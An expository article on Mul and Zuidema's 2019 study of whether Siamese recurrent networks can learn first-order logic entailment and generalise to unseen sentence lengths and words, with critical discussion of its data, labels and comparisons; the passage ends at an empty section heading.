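# Mul and Zuidema's 2019 Study of Recurrent Networks Learning First-Order Logic

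## The question and the logic task

In June 2019, Mathijs Mul and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam published *Siamese recurrent networks learn first-order logic reasoning and exhibit zero-shot compositional generalization*, a study of whether neural networks can learn to recognise the logical relation between two sentences. A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, example by example, until the outputs come close to the right answers. The network receives each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word. Mul and Zuidema trained small networks on pairs of sentences from an artificial language, such as "all Germans love all Romans" and "some Europeans like some Italians". The most successful type gave the right relation for 96.0% of new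 pairs, and it also handled some sentence lengths and words absent from its training.

The paper grew out of Mul's 2018 master's thesis, *Recognizing Logical Entailment*, which Zuidema supervised. Zuidema publishes as Willem but appears in the thesis's acknowledgements as Jelle.

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Anna is a Roman" entails "Anna is an Italian". First-order logic is the standard formal logic of "all", "some", "not" and predicates that apply to one or more things, such as "is a Roman" or "loves". Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations correctly by having learned the parts and the rules for combining them. Someone who knows the words "not", "all", "Romans", "fear" and "children" can understand "not all Romans fear all children" without having seen that sentence before. Researchers had argued for three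 decades over whether neural networks can do the same.

### The dispute over composition

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. A traveller can learn one line from a phrase book and nothing else, but native speakers never know their language that way. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts, and that each part contributes roughly the same meaning wherever it appears. They argued that networks have no such parts. What one node stands for doesn't constrain what the others stand for, so a network could have one thought without the other.

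Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument also covered entailment. "Is a brown cow" entails "is brown" because "brown" is part of the longer phrase and keeps its meaning there, and many other phrases follow the same pattern. They expected a similar regularity in reasoning. A mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" should also infer P from "P and Q". They allowed that a symbol-processing mind might run on a network. This left network researchers with an awkward task, which *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) describes as explaining systematicity without merely implementing the classical architecture. The article lists several models that their designers or others had offered as explanations, but says it is generally unclear whether they succeed.

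Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, proposed a more exact limit. Suppose a network learns to copy strings of five binary digits, and every string in its training ends in 0. People who study the same examples copy 11111 correctly. Marcus argued that the networks then in common use, including simple recurrent ones, cannot learn to do this because no training example ended in 1.

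Mul and Zuidema cite both works, along with more recent negative results by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, for the claim that networks associate and do not compose. The two older arguments differ because Marcus sets compositionality aside as outside his article's scope and deals with rules that hold for any item. A test with new arrangements of familiar words is relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, but to answer Marcus, a network has to handle inputs with features that never appeared in its training.

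### The earlier data and Mul's objections

Mul built on the work of Bowman, Potts and Manning (2015), who trained two tree-shaped networks in *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics*. Such networks combine word embeddings in the order of the sentence's parse tree. They learned from pairs such as "all warthogs walk" and "all warthogs move". The right answers came from natural logic, a rule system that works directly on English-like sentences. The stronger network scored 99.7% on sentences that were not in the training data.

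A much cruder "bag of words" model, which adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence and ignores their order, did nearly as well, scoring 93.9%. Bowman and colleagues attributed this to the uniformity of their sentences, in which order mattered only for the placement of "not". Their paper also contains a harder test, on formulas of propositional logic with up to twelve operators, where the same kind of model scored only 66.6% even on its training data. Mul's complaint that the task might be trivial therefore applies only to the paper's sentences with quantifiers ("all", "most", "two" and so on).

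The language was also very small. Ten quantifiers, five nouns, four verbs and two places for an optional "not" make 800 sentences and 640,000 ordered pairs. Each training set held about 27,000 pairs, or 4.2% of the total, which Mul considered excessive.

The labels were also a problem. Natural logic cannot derive some elementary equivalences, such as the one between "not all warthogs walk" and "some warthogs do not walk", and Mul also found plain errors. For example, "all turtles walk" and "all turtles not move" were labelled as unrelated, although walking is a way of moving, so they cannot both be true if turtles exist. Mul suspected Bowman's code more than natural logic itself.

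To see how widespread the problem was, Mul took one of Bowman's five data sets, removed every pair containing "most" (which first-order logic cannot express) and recomputed the labels. Of the roughly 22,000 remaining training pairs, 45.3% got a different label. The share of logically unrelated pairs rose from about 30% to about 61%, because the old procedure had often labeled unrelated pairs as related. Mul checked only samples of the disagreements by hand, but repeatedly found errors in the old labels.

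The new labels also lowered the bag-of-words model's score. It scored 78.0% on a new, rebalanced data set in Bowman's language, compared with 93.0% when Mul reran the original experiment, while the stronger tree-shaped network stayed above 98%. Mul had no firm explanation for the difference.

### A language of 6,400 sentences

For the new language Mul kept only the quantifiers "all" and "some". Numbers such as "two" and "three" made the logical formulas long and the proofs slow. There are five nouns (Romans, Italians, Germans, Europeans, children) and four verbs (fear, hate, like, love). Every verb takes an object, so each sentence draws two nouns from the same list, and word order starts to matter: "all Romans love some Germans" and "some Germans love all Romans" contain exactly the same words. All sentences follow one pattern:

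(not) all/some (not) noun (not) verb all/some (not) noun

The brackets mark the four places where a "not" can appear. Mul left out a fifth, before the second quantifier, to keep the sentences somewhat readable. A sentence with no "not" has five words, and one with all four has nine. Multiplying the choices from left to right gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 6,400 sentences. Any sentence can pair with any other or with itself, so there are 6,400 × 6,400 = 40,960,000 ordered pairs.

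The English is clumsy, and a "not" before the verb negates the whole phrase that follows, so to "not like some Europeans" is to like no Europeans. One of the paper's sample pairs depends on this reading, in which "all Europeans like some Italians" entails "not some Italians not like some Europeans". The second sentence means that every Italian likes at least one European. This follows from the first because Italians are Europeans, so every Italian likes some Italian, who is also a European.

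As this example shows, the labels depend on how the words' meanings are related as well as on the logic. In Mul's vocabulary, all Romans are Italians, all Italians and Germans are Europeans, and no German is an Italian. Children overlap with every other group. Whoever loves someone also likes them, and nobody both loves and hates the same person.

### Seven relations and how a pair gets its label

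Like Bowman and colleagues, Mul used seven relations from the natural logic of Bill MacCartney and Christopher Manning. Each relation is defined between two sets, x and y, within a universe D. A sentence corresponds to the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

| Relation | Definition | Example with words | Meaning for two sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa | True in exactly the same worlds |
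| Forward entailment | x ⊂ y | turtle, reptile | The left guarantees the right, but not the reverse |
| Backward entailment | x ⊃ y | reptile, turtle | The right guarantees the left, but not the reverse |
| Negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = D | able, unable | Exactly one of them is true |
| Alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ D | turtle, warthog | Never both true, possibly both false |
| Cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = D | animal, non-turtle | Never both false, possibly both true |
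| Independence | anything else | turtle, pet | None of the above |

Labelling a pair begins with a translation into first-order logic. "All Europeans love all Germans", for example, becomes

∀x(European(x) → ∀y(German(y) → love(x,y)))

or in words: for every x, if x is a European, then for every y, if y is a German, x loves y. "Some" becomes ∃, "there is", and joins its two conditions with ∧, "and". The facts about word meanings go in as axioms, statements that the proof may take for granted. "Every Roman is an Italian" is ∀x(Roman(x) → Italian(x)). Since each extra axiom slows the search for a proof, the procedure keeps only those that concern words in the two sentences.

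The procedure then tests whether the left sentence entails the right one and whether the right entails the left. If both hold, the label is equivalence; if only one holds, it is forward or backward entailment. If neither holds, the procedure tests whether the sentences can both be true and whether they can both be false. If neither is possible, the label is negation. If they can both be false but not both true, it is alternation, and if they can both be true but not both false, it is cover. If both are possible, the sentences are independent. Each pair needs at most four proofs.

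Two existing programs check whether a conclusion follows from the premise and the axioms. Prover9 looks for a proof by contradiction. It assumes that the conclusion is false and derives consequences until two of them contradict each other. If it finds no proof in time, Mace4 looks for a countermodel, a small imaginary world in which the premise and the axioms are true and the conclusion is false. The two methods cannot give conflicting results, because first-order logic has proof systems that prove all valid conclusions and nothing else.

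In first-order logic, "all Germans love all Romans" is true even in a world without Germans, though in ordinary usage it suggests that there are some. Natural logic rules out empty nouns, and Mul followed it by adding an axiom such as "there is a German" where a sentence needs one. The thesis states this rule for sentences that open with "all" or "not all" but does not mention those that open with "not some". If the code follows that wording exactly, two sentences with the same meaning could get different labels. "All Germans not fear all Europeans" would entail "some Germans not fear all Europeans", but the equivalent "not some Germans fear all Europeans" would not.

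### One pair worked through

The thesis's first appendix reproduces the programs' output for "all Germans love all Romans" as premise and "some Europeans like some Italians" as conclusion:

Premise: ∀x(German(x) → ∀y(Roman(y) → love(x,y)))

Conclusion: ∃x(European(x) ∧ ∃y(Italian(y) ∧ like(x,y)))

There are five axioms. Every German is a European, every Roman is an Italian, whoever loves someone likes them, there is a German, and there is a Roman. Prover9's proof has 22 lines, seven of which just state the premise, the axioms and the goal. The rest comes down to this:

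1. There is a German; call this person c1. There is a Roman; call this person c2.
2. By the premise, c1 loves c2.
3. Whoever loves someone likes them, so c1 likes c2.
4. c1 is a European, because every German is. c2 is an Italian, because every Roman is.
5. Now suppose the conclusion is false, so that no European likes any Italian. Then c1 does not like c2, which contradicts step 3. The conclusion must be true.

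The proof needs both existence axioms, which supply c1 and c2. In a world with no Germans, the premise is true by default because there is no German who could fail to love a Roman, yet it may still be the case that no European likes an Italian. The premise can also be true and the conclusion false in a world with Germans but no Romans.

A world of two people, a German and a Roman, shows that the reverse entailment fails. The German likes the Roman but does not love them, and there are no other feelings in this world. All five axioms hold and some European likes some Italian, but it is false that all Germans love all Romans. With a proof in one direction and a countermodel in the other, the procedure labels the pair forward entailment and stops after two of its four possible tests.

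### How much of the language the training set covers

The training set has slightly fewer than 30,000 pairs, or 0.07% of the 41 million. Mul points out that this fraction is sixty times smaller than Bowman's 4.2%, and Mul and Zuidema also stress that training covers only a tiny part of the space. The figure is correct, but it overstates how sparse the training set is. Each pair contains two sentences, so 30,000 pairs have 60,000 sentence slots, and the language has only 6,400 sentences. On average, a training sentence therefore appears about nine times or more, each time with a different partner. Bowman's data has 54,000 slots for fewer than 800 sentences, or at least 67 appearances each. By this measure the new training set is about seven times sparser than Bowman's, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the sixtyfold difference Mul cites.

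Mul and Zuidema write that sentences occur at most once in the data, but given these numbers, that can only be true of sentence pairs. According to the thesis, no sentence appears in both the training set and the test set, so a network cannot pass the test by memorizing individual sentences. The test set has 7,500 pairs in the thesis and about 5,000 in the paper.

The network is trained extensively on the parts of the test sentences. Every sentence consists of one of 40 openings, such as "not all Romans", and one of 160 verb phrases, such as "fear all not Italians". If these were spread evenly over the 60,000 sentence places in the training data, each opening would appear about 1,500 times and each verb phrase about 375 times. A typical test sentence joins two halves that each appeared often in training, but never together. Handling such a sentence is a mild form of compositional generalisation,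 close to the step from "John loves the girl" to "the girl loves John". It does not address Marcus's problem of unfamiliar features.

The language also uses only a small part of first-order logic. Mul and Zuidema partly concede this when they write that it lacks the logic's full expressive power. Each sentence has one verb and two quantifiers, with no "and", "or" or "if", no names and no subordinate clauses. Each inference has a single premise. Mul lists longer sentences, connectives and multiple premises among the next things to try. The language is also finite, since sentences have at most nine words, so one could in principle store them all in a table. Bowman and colleagues' propositional formulas were harder in this respect, because they have no maximum length and the tests included formulas with three times as many operators as any in training.

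## The Siamese network and what it learned

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time. After each word it updates its hidden vector, a list of numbers that carries information about the sentence so far. Mul and Zuidema run both sentences of a pair through the same recurrent network and compare the two resulting vectors, a design called a Siamese network. Because the weights are the same for both sentences, a sentence gets the same vector whether it comes first or second in the pair. A recurrent network receives only the words in order, whereas the tree-shaped networks of Bowman and colleagues also receive a parse tree.

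### One pair through the network

The worked proof used the pair "all Germans love all Romans" and "some Europeans like some Italians", for which the right answer is forward entailment. To process the first sentence, the network starts with a hidden vector of 128 zeros. It looks up the embedding of "all", a list of 25 numbers, and computes a new hidden vector from the embedding and the old hidden vector. It then does the same for "Germans", "love", "all" and "Romans". The hidden vector after "Romans" represents the whole sentence. The network processes the second sentence in the same way, again starting from zeros.

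The upper part of the network, which Mul adopted from Bowman, joins the two sentence vectors into one list of 256 numbers. A comparison layer computes 75 weighted sums of these numbers and shrinks any negative sums to a hundredth of their size. A classification layer then computes seven scores, one for each relation. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives seven probabilities that add up to 1. The network's answer is the relation with the highest probability.

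Training adjusts the word embeddings along with the other weights. Each network went through the training set 50 times.

### The recurrent units

Mul tried three kinds of recurrent unit, which differ in how they update the hidden vector. The simplest is the SRN (simple recurrent network):

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the embedding of the t-th word, and h_{t−1} is the hidden vector from the previous step. W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Each new word changes the entire hidden vector, so in a nine-word sentence, information about an opening "not" has to last through eight more updates.

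The GRU (gated recurrent unit) can protect parts of the hidden vector from change. It has two gates, r and z, which are lists of 128 numbers between 0 and 1:

r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)

z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

h̃_t = tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(r_t ⊗ h_{t−1}) + b_h)

h_t = z_t ⊗ h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) ⊗ h̃_t

The function σ maps numbers to values between 0 and 1, and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The third line computes a candidate for the new hidden vector, and the reset gate r controls how much of the old vector goes into it. The update gate z then mixes the old vector with the candidate. If an entry of z is 0.9, the new value is 90% old and 10% candidate. When an entry of z stays close to 1, the matching entry of the hidden vector can keep information almost unchanged from the first word to the last.

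The LSTM (long short-term memory) is an older and larger design with three gates and a separate memory cell.

The networks are small. The version with a GRU has about 79,000 parameters, the one with an SRN about 40,000 and the one with an LSTM about 99,000. Each of the GRU's three sets of weights has 128 × 25 + 128 × 128 + 128 = 19,712 parameters, or 59,136 in all. The comparison layer adds 19,275, the classification layer 532 and the embeddings of the twelve words 300.

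### Accuracy on new sentences

Mul and Zuidema trained every network five times from different random starting weights. The table gives the average accuracy and, after the ± sign, the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Network | Training pairs (%) | Test pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 55.9 ± 0.7 | 51.3 ± 0.5 |
| Tree-shaped, matrix | 83.0 ± 9.8 | 81.7 ± 9.8 |
| Tree-shaped, tensor | 99.0 ± 0.1 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
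| SRN | 97.9 ± 0.2 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| GRU | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| LSTM | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 94.6 ± 2.0 |

The bag-of-words model did well on Bowman's original data but fails here even on the pairs it trained on. It represents each sentence as the sum of its word embeddings, so sentences with the same words in a different order get the same sum. This did little harm in Bowman's language, where the 800 sentences have 600 different sums. The new language has 6,400 sentences but only 900 different sums, so about seven sentences share each one, and the model cannot learn to tell them apart.

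### Do recurrent networks beat tree-shaped ones?

Mul and Zuidema conclude that recurrent networks can outperform tree-shaped networks, even though the tree-shaped ones are given the structure of each sentence. The table's support for this is weaker than it seems. The LSTM is only half a point ahead of the tensor network, and the LSTM's results vary by 2.0 points between runs. The SRN leads the matrix network by 5.6 points, but the matrix network's results vary by 9.8. Only the GRU's lead of 1.9 points over the tensor network is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

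The networks also differ in more than their use of a tree. The matrix network repeatedly combines two vectors of 25 numbers into one of the same size by taking weighted sums. The tensor network does the same but also multiplies entries of the two vectors with each other. Both therefore represent a whole sentence with 25 numbers, while the recurrent networks use 128. (One passage on starting weights, in both the thesis and the paper, gives the recurrent networks' sentence vectors 25 numbers too, but this conflicts with the rest of the description and is probably left over from the tree-shaped networks.) The layers' dimensions imply about 68,000 weights for the tensor network and about 6,000 for the matrix network.

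Mul also penalized large weights when training the tree-shaped networks, using the penalty strengths Bowman had chosen for other data. The recurrent networks were trained without this penalty because it weakens their memory. Mul warns that this difference distorts the comparison of training scores, and it could also affect the test scores. A GRU with 25-number sentence vectors would have made a fairer comparison, but neither the thesis nor the paper reports one.

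Evans, Saxton and colleagues found the opposite order in *Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (2018). They trained networks on 100,000 pairs of propositional formulas to judge whether the first formula entails the second. Each formula appeared in one "yes" pair and one "no" pair, so a network could not guess the answer from one formula alone. On formulas like those in training, a Siamese LSTM scored 68.3% and the best standard tree-shaped network scored 77.8%. On formulas with 15 to 20 operators, more than the ten or fewer requested for training, they scored 58.1% and 74.2%.

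Vector size is a less likely explanation here, because Evans and colleagues tried the same range of layer sizes for both types of network. However, the tree-shaped networks gained 7 to 15 points from a training technique that randomly renames the variables, while most of the weaker networks gained only 2 or 3. The tree-shaped networks' lead on the shorter formulas may depend on this technique.

Differences between the two languages probably explain much of the disagreement. Propositional formulas can nest in many different ways, so a network without a parse tree has to infer which parts belong together. Mul's sentences all follow one pattern, with only the places of "not" varying, so a parse tree adds little information beyond the word order. The GRU's result shows that a network can handle this language without a tree, but it is weak evidence about languages with deeper nesting.

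### Looking inside the GRU

Mul examined the best single GRU, which scored 96.8% on the test set. To check that the recurrent part mattered, Mul replaced its weights with random ones and kept the trained upper layers. Average accuracy over five such networks fell to 22.0%, probably no better than always choosing the most common relation. The upper layers alone therefore cannot explain the GRU's success. But they had been trained with the original sentence vectors, so any unfamiliar vectors would probably have lowered their accuracy. Retraining the upper layers on top of random recurrent weights would show more directly how much the recurrent part had to learn.

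Mul also tested whether the recurrent networks would do better if they saw the parse tree, written as brackets between the words. The GRU scored 96.2% with all brackets and 95.2% with a random half of them, against 96.0% without any. The LSTM fell from 94.6% to 90.6% in both cases. The SRN fell from 87.3% to 82.4% with all brackets and to 72.0% with half. Mul concludes that the networks either don't rely on the hierarchy or don't recognise brackets as a sign of it. A simpler explanation may be that every sentence in this language has only one possible parse, so the brackets add no information, and they stretch a nine-word sentence to 25 symbols.

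The GRU's errors were less varied than the tensor network's. About 90% of them involved independence, as either the correct answer or the predicted one, whereas the tensor network also often confused closely related relations, such as equivalence and forward entailment. When Mul reduced the GRU's sentence vectors to two dimensions, sentences and their negations fell on opposite sides of an almost straight line. So the first word of a sentence can still have a large effect on the final vector, though the plot leaves out most of the 128 dimensions.

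### Diagnostic classifiers

For a more precise test, Mul used diagnostic classifiers, a technique from Zuidema's group. A diagnostic classifier is a very simple model trained to predict a chosen feature, such as a word's position in the sentence, from the GRU's hidden vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors must contain information about that feature in an accessible form.

Mul ran all the sentences through the GRU, saved the hidden vector after every word and labelled it with the right value of the feature. After removing duplicates, Mul trained a logistic regression on about 11,000 vectors and tested it on about 3,000 others. The regression relies on weighted sums of each vector's 128 numbers. There should have been at most 8,089 distinct vectors, because the language has only that many different sentence beginnings and the same beginning should always produce the same vector. Some duplicates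 must have survived, perhaps because of rounding differences, so not all the test vectors were new.

| Feature of the word just read | Accuracy | What is enough to work it out |
|---|---|---|
| Type: quantifier, noun, verb or "not" | 99.9% | The word itself |
| Whether it is negated | 99.5% | Whether the previous word was "not" |
| Depth in the parse tree | 99.1% | Its type, whether "not" precedes it, and whether the verb has already appeared |
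| Position in the sentence | 75.3% | A count of the words so far |
| Monotonicity direction | 62.5% | The quantifiers and the places of "not" |

As the last column shows, the three highest scores require little knowledge of grammar. The GRU produces each vector just after reading the word, so the word's type should be easy to recover. Words occur at only three tree depths, and a few simple cues determine which, so Mul warns against concluding that the GRU builds a tree. Position is harder to recover because the number of earlier "not"s varies, and most of the classifier's errors there were off by one.

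Mul does not report results for an untrained GRU, which would have been a useful comparison because its hidden vectors also depend on the latest words. Even when a feature is easy to read from the trained GRU's vectors, the network may not use it to choose a relation. Testing this would require changing that information in the vectors and seeing whether the answers change.

Monotonicity is more closely tied to logic. A place in a sentence is upward monotone if the sentence stays true when a broader term replaces the one there, as when "some Romans love all Germans" becomes "some Italians love all Germans". A place is downward monotone if a narrower term keeps the sentence true, as when "all Italians love all Germans" becomes "all Romans love all Germans". Natural logic uses these directions to derive entailments. Mul's classifier usually classified quantifiers and "not" correctly as having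 no direction, but it distinguished upward from downward only slightly better than chance. Mul concluded that the GRU probably doesn't use a monotonicity calculus.

That conclusion is doubtful because many of the labels appear to be wrong. A "not" before the verb applies to the whole verb phrase, so it reverses the direction of the last noun as well as the verb, but Mul assumed that it reverses only the verb's. Half of all sentences contain this "not". One of Mul's examples is "all children not like all not Europeans", which means that every child fails to like at least one non-European. The sentence stays true if "Germans" replaces "Europeans", because every non-European is also a non-German. "Europeans" is therefore downward monotone, as the classifier predicted, but Mul labeled it upward and counted the prediction as an error. Even with correct labels, a low score would show only that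 weighted sums cannot recover the feature, which the GRU might store in a more complicated form.

### Sixteen opening combinations

In an appendix, Mul tested whether the GRU uses logical connections between different kinds of sentence. A sentence can open with "all", "some", "not all" or "not some", so a pair has one of 16 combinations of openings. Mul first divided the original data by combination and trained separate networks on each set of about 2,000 pairs. The GRUs averaged 81%, compared with 96% for a GRU trained on everything. This drop is hard to interpret because each separate network had far less training data.

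Mul therefore generated about 7,000 training pairs for each combination. The separate GRUs now averaged 91%. A GRU trained on a mixed set of about the same size scored only 83%, which suggests that the mixture is harder to learn than a single combination. Yet the GRU trained on the full original data did better than the separate GRUs, reaching 96% with only about 2,000 pairs per combination. The SRN gained much less, scoring 87% on the full data compared with an average of 86% for the separate SRNs.

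Mul reads this as evidence that the GRU generalises logically, so that what it learns about "some" and "not all", for example, helps it with "some" and "all". This is possible, but the GRU may also have benefited from learning things unrelated to the opening quantifiers. All 16 combinations use the same nouns and verbs. The GRU trained on the full data had nearly 30,000 pairs from which to learn that Romans are Italians and that loving excludes hating, while each specialised network had only 7,000. A more direct test would be to train a GRU on 15 of the combinations and test it on the remaining one.

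## Tests on unseen sentence lengths and unseen words

In two further sets of tests, Mul and Zuidema measured what they call zero-shot generalisation, or performance on types of example that did not occur in training. In one set, they trained networks without sentences of certain lengths and then tested them on those lengths. In the other, they replaced words in the test sentences with words that were not in the training data. They base their claim that the networks generalise compositionally mainly on these results.

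### Sentences of unseen length

Sentences in this language get longer only by adding "not", up to nine words, as in "not all not Romans not love all not Germans". Testing on unseen lengths therefore means testing on unseen numbers of "not". Mul reasoned that a perfectly compositional network should handle any combination of "not"s once it has been trained on the word in each of its four possible positions.

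Mul ran two experiments, each with about 30,000 training pairs and 5,000 test pairs. The number of sentences of each length follows from the grammar. For example, there are 400 sentences without "not" and six ways to place two "not"s in the four possible positions, so there are 2,400 sentences with two "not"s.

| Words | "Not"s | Sentences | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
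| 5 | 0 | 400 | Training | Training |
| 6 | 1 | 1,600 | Training | Test |
| 7 | 2 | 2,400 | Training | Training |
| 8 | 3 | 1,600 | Test | Training |
| 9 | 4 | 400 | Test | Test |

All the networks learned their training pairs almost perfectly, but their test scores differed widely:

| Network | First experiment: test on 8 and 9 words (%) | Second experiment: test on 6 and 9 words (%) |
|---|---|---|
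| SRN | 47.9 | 28.8 |
| GRU | 51.9 | 90.4 |
| LSTM | 54.5 | 88.8 |

Only the thesis gives figures for the first experiment. In the paper, Mul and Zuidema write just that the scores were low. By Mul's standard, the first training set was sufficient, since it contained "not" in every place and in every pair of places. Mul still saw signs of limited compositional learning, because always choosing the most common relation would have scored only 25.8%. That baseline is low, since even the bag-of-words model scored 51.3% on the standard test set.

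### Does the gap explain the difference?

Mul's explanation is that lengths 5, 6 and 7 form an unbroken range, which suggests that no other lengths exist, so a network specialises in that range. Leaving out length 6 indicates that other lengths are possible.

It is hard to see how such a cue would work. Training rewards the network only for choosing the right relation, so there is no obvious reason for it to register which lengths are missing. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) found in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* that networks that generate sequences can specialise in the lengths they train on. Those trained to predict where a sequence ends sorted their hidden vectors by position and handled longer sequences badly. Those trained without that task could close brackets in sequences ten times longer than any in training. Mul's networks never have to predict where a sentence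 ends.

Besides the gap, the experiments differ in how many more "not"s the longest test sentences have than the longest training sentences. They have two more in the first experiment but only one more in the second, because the second training set includes sentences with three "not"s.

This difference matters if recurrent networks fail mainly when they reach unfamiliar hidden vectors. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, proposed this explanation for much larger networks that predict the next word of a text. They continued training such networks, starting each sequence from the final hidden vector of another sequence instead of from zeros. After 500 more steps, about 0.1% of the original training, networks trained on sequences of about 2,000 words or word pieces could handle 128,000. The extra training exposed the networks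 to a wider range of hidden vectors and did not require a gap in the training lengths.

In Mul's first experiment, a nine-word test sentence departs from the training sentences after "not all not Romans", because none of them continues with a third "not". Its last five words therefore all produce hidden vectors that did not occur in training. In the second experiment, some eight-word training sentences begin with the same seven words, "not all not Romans not love all", so only the last two words produce new vectors. In a six-word sentence, only the last word or two do. On this account, the second test should be easier, with or without a cue.

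Training on lengths 5 to 8 and testing on length 9 would help distinguish the two explanations. This training set has no gap in lengths, so Mul's account predicts a low score, while the hidden-vector account predicts a fairly high one. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports such a test.

The SRN fits neither explanation well, since it did worse in the second experiment than in the first. Mul and Zuidema suggest that the gates of the GRU and LSTM are crucial. This is plausible because gates help a network retain information, but the experiments do not show what went wrong in the SRN.

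### How much of the test concerns longer sentences?

In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019), extrapolation means handling inputs longer than the longest one in training. Six-word sentences do not meet this definition, because the network trained on both shorter and longer ones. Only the nine-word sentences do, and they are a minority. Of the 2,000 possible test sentences, 1,600 have six words and 400 have nine. If Mul sampled them evenly, the pairs divide as follows:

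- both sentences have six words: 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
- one has six words and the other nine: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%
- both have nine words: 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Neither text gives the accuracy for each length, and the GRU's overall score of 90.4% does not establish that it handles longer sentences successfully. It could have got every pair in which both sentences had nine words wrong and still reached 90.4% by getting 94.2% of the other pairs right. It cannot have failed on nine-word sentences altogether, because even with a perfect score on pairs of six-word sentences, it would have needed about 73% on the remaining 36% of pairs, which each include a nine-word sentence. But 73% is well below its usual accuracy.

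The shares are also only estimates, because Mul discarded many pairs of logically independent sentences to keep that relation from dominating the data. If independence is more common at some lengths than at others, discarding those pairs changed the mix of lengths in the test, which would also change the limits above.

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, trained a small network to track five coloured balls through 2 to 10 swaps. The network applies the same layers repeatedly, more often for longer problems. It was right about all five balls in every new example with 2 to 10 swaps, in 90.6% of those with 11 to 19, and in only 4.6% of those with 20 to 40. A single average would have hidden both the high accuracy just beyond the training range and the sharp drop at greater lengths. Tests in Mul's language could not show such a drop, because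 its sentences stop at nine words.

The results for six-word sentences are more solid. Under even sampling, the GRU must have got at least 85% of the pairs with only six-word sentences right, even if it made no errors on the rest. It could therefore largely handle sentences with one "not" after training on sentences with zero, two and three. This is not trivial, since the SRN can have got at most 45% of these pairs right, although six words is within its training range.

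### Replacing words

In the earlier experiments, the network learned its embeddings during training, so a word absent from training had no usable vector. For the tests on new words, Mul therefore switched to GloVe embeddings, which are lists of 50 numbers computed beforehand from Wikipedia and a large collection of news text. GloVe derives them from counts of how often words occur together, so words used in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. Mul kept these vectors fixed while training the rest of the network, so a new word could be added afterwards by looking up its vector.

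Five GRUs trained in this way averaged 95.9% on the standard test set, about the same as before. Mul used only the best one, which scored 97.1%, for the tests with new words. For each test, Mul took the test pairs containing a certain word, replaced that word throughout and measured the accuracy again.

Some replacements were synonyms, such as "adore" for "love". Others were what Mul calls ontological twins of the original word, meaning that they have the same logical relations to every other word in the vocabulary. For example, "Venetians" can replace "Romans" because Venetians, like Romans, are Italians and Europeans but not Germans, and some of them are children. Neither kind of replacement changes the correct answer.

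The table also gives the cosine distance between the old and new vectors. This is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

| Old word | Accuracy (%) | New word | Cosine distance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 97.0 | adore | 0.57 | 92.5 |
| fear | 97.2 | dread | 0.39 | 91.3 |
| hate | 97.4 | detest | 0.56 | 48.2 |
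| Romans | 97.3 | Venetians | 0.28 | 97.3 |
| | | Neapolitans | 0.57 | 95.4 |
| | | Milanese | 0.72 | 95.4 |
| Germans | 96.8 | Polish | 0.37 | 96.3 |
| | | Dutch | 0.40 | 78.3 |
| | | Spanish | 0.50 | 62.9 |
| children | 98.3 | kids | 0.21 | 91.9 |
| | | women | 0.24 | 91.8 |
| | | students | 0.27 | 94.6 |
| | | linguists | 0.92 | 86.3 |

Mul then replaced several nouns at once. The GRU scored 93.5% when "Parisians" replaced "Romans" and "French" replaced "Italians". Also replacing "Germans" with "Polish" left the score almost unchanged at 93.9%, but then replacing "Europeans" with "Eurasians" lowered it to 87.6%. When "students" also replaced "children", none of the original five nouns remained, and the GRU still scored 86.7%.

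The scores fell much further when the new nouns came from other subjects:

| Subject | Romans | Italians | Germans | Europeans | children | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | rabbits | rodents | cats | mammals | pets | 59.0 |
| Religion | calvinists | protestants | catholics | christians | orthodox | 56.3 |
| America | Clevelanders | Ohioans | Californians | Americans | women | 58.2 |

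Two of these sets fit the required relations poorly. Rabbits are not rodents, and in the religious sense "orthodox" does not overlap with "protestants" the way "children" overlaps with "Italians". But the American set fits well and scored no better, so these mismatches probably do not explain the low scores.

In the thesis, Mul called the word tests "one-shot" learning, which means classifying examples correctly after seeing at most a few like them. The paper presents the same results as "zero-shot". This is the better term for the GRU, which never trained on the new words, but it does not apply to GloVe, which had processed many sentences containing them. Later citations can omit this qualification. For example, *Generalized Quantifiers as a Source of Error in Multilingual NLU Benchmarks* (2022) credits the study with showing "zero-shot generalization ability" and does not mention the embeddings.

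### The argument against memorising and interpolating

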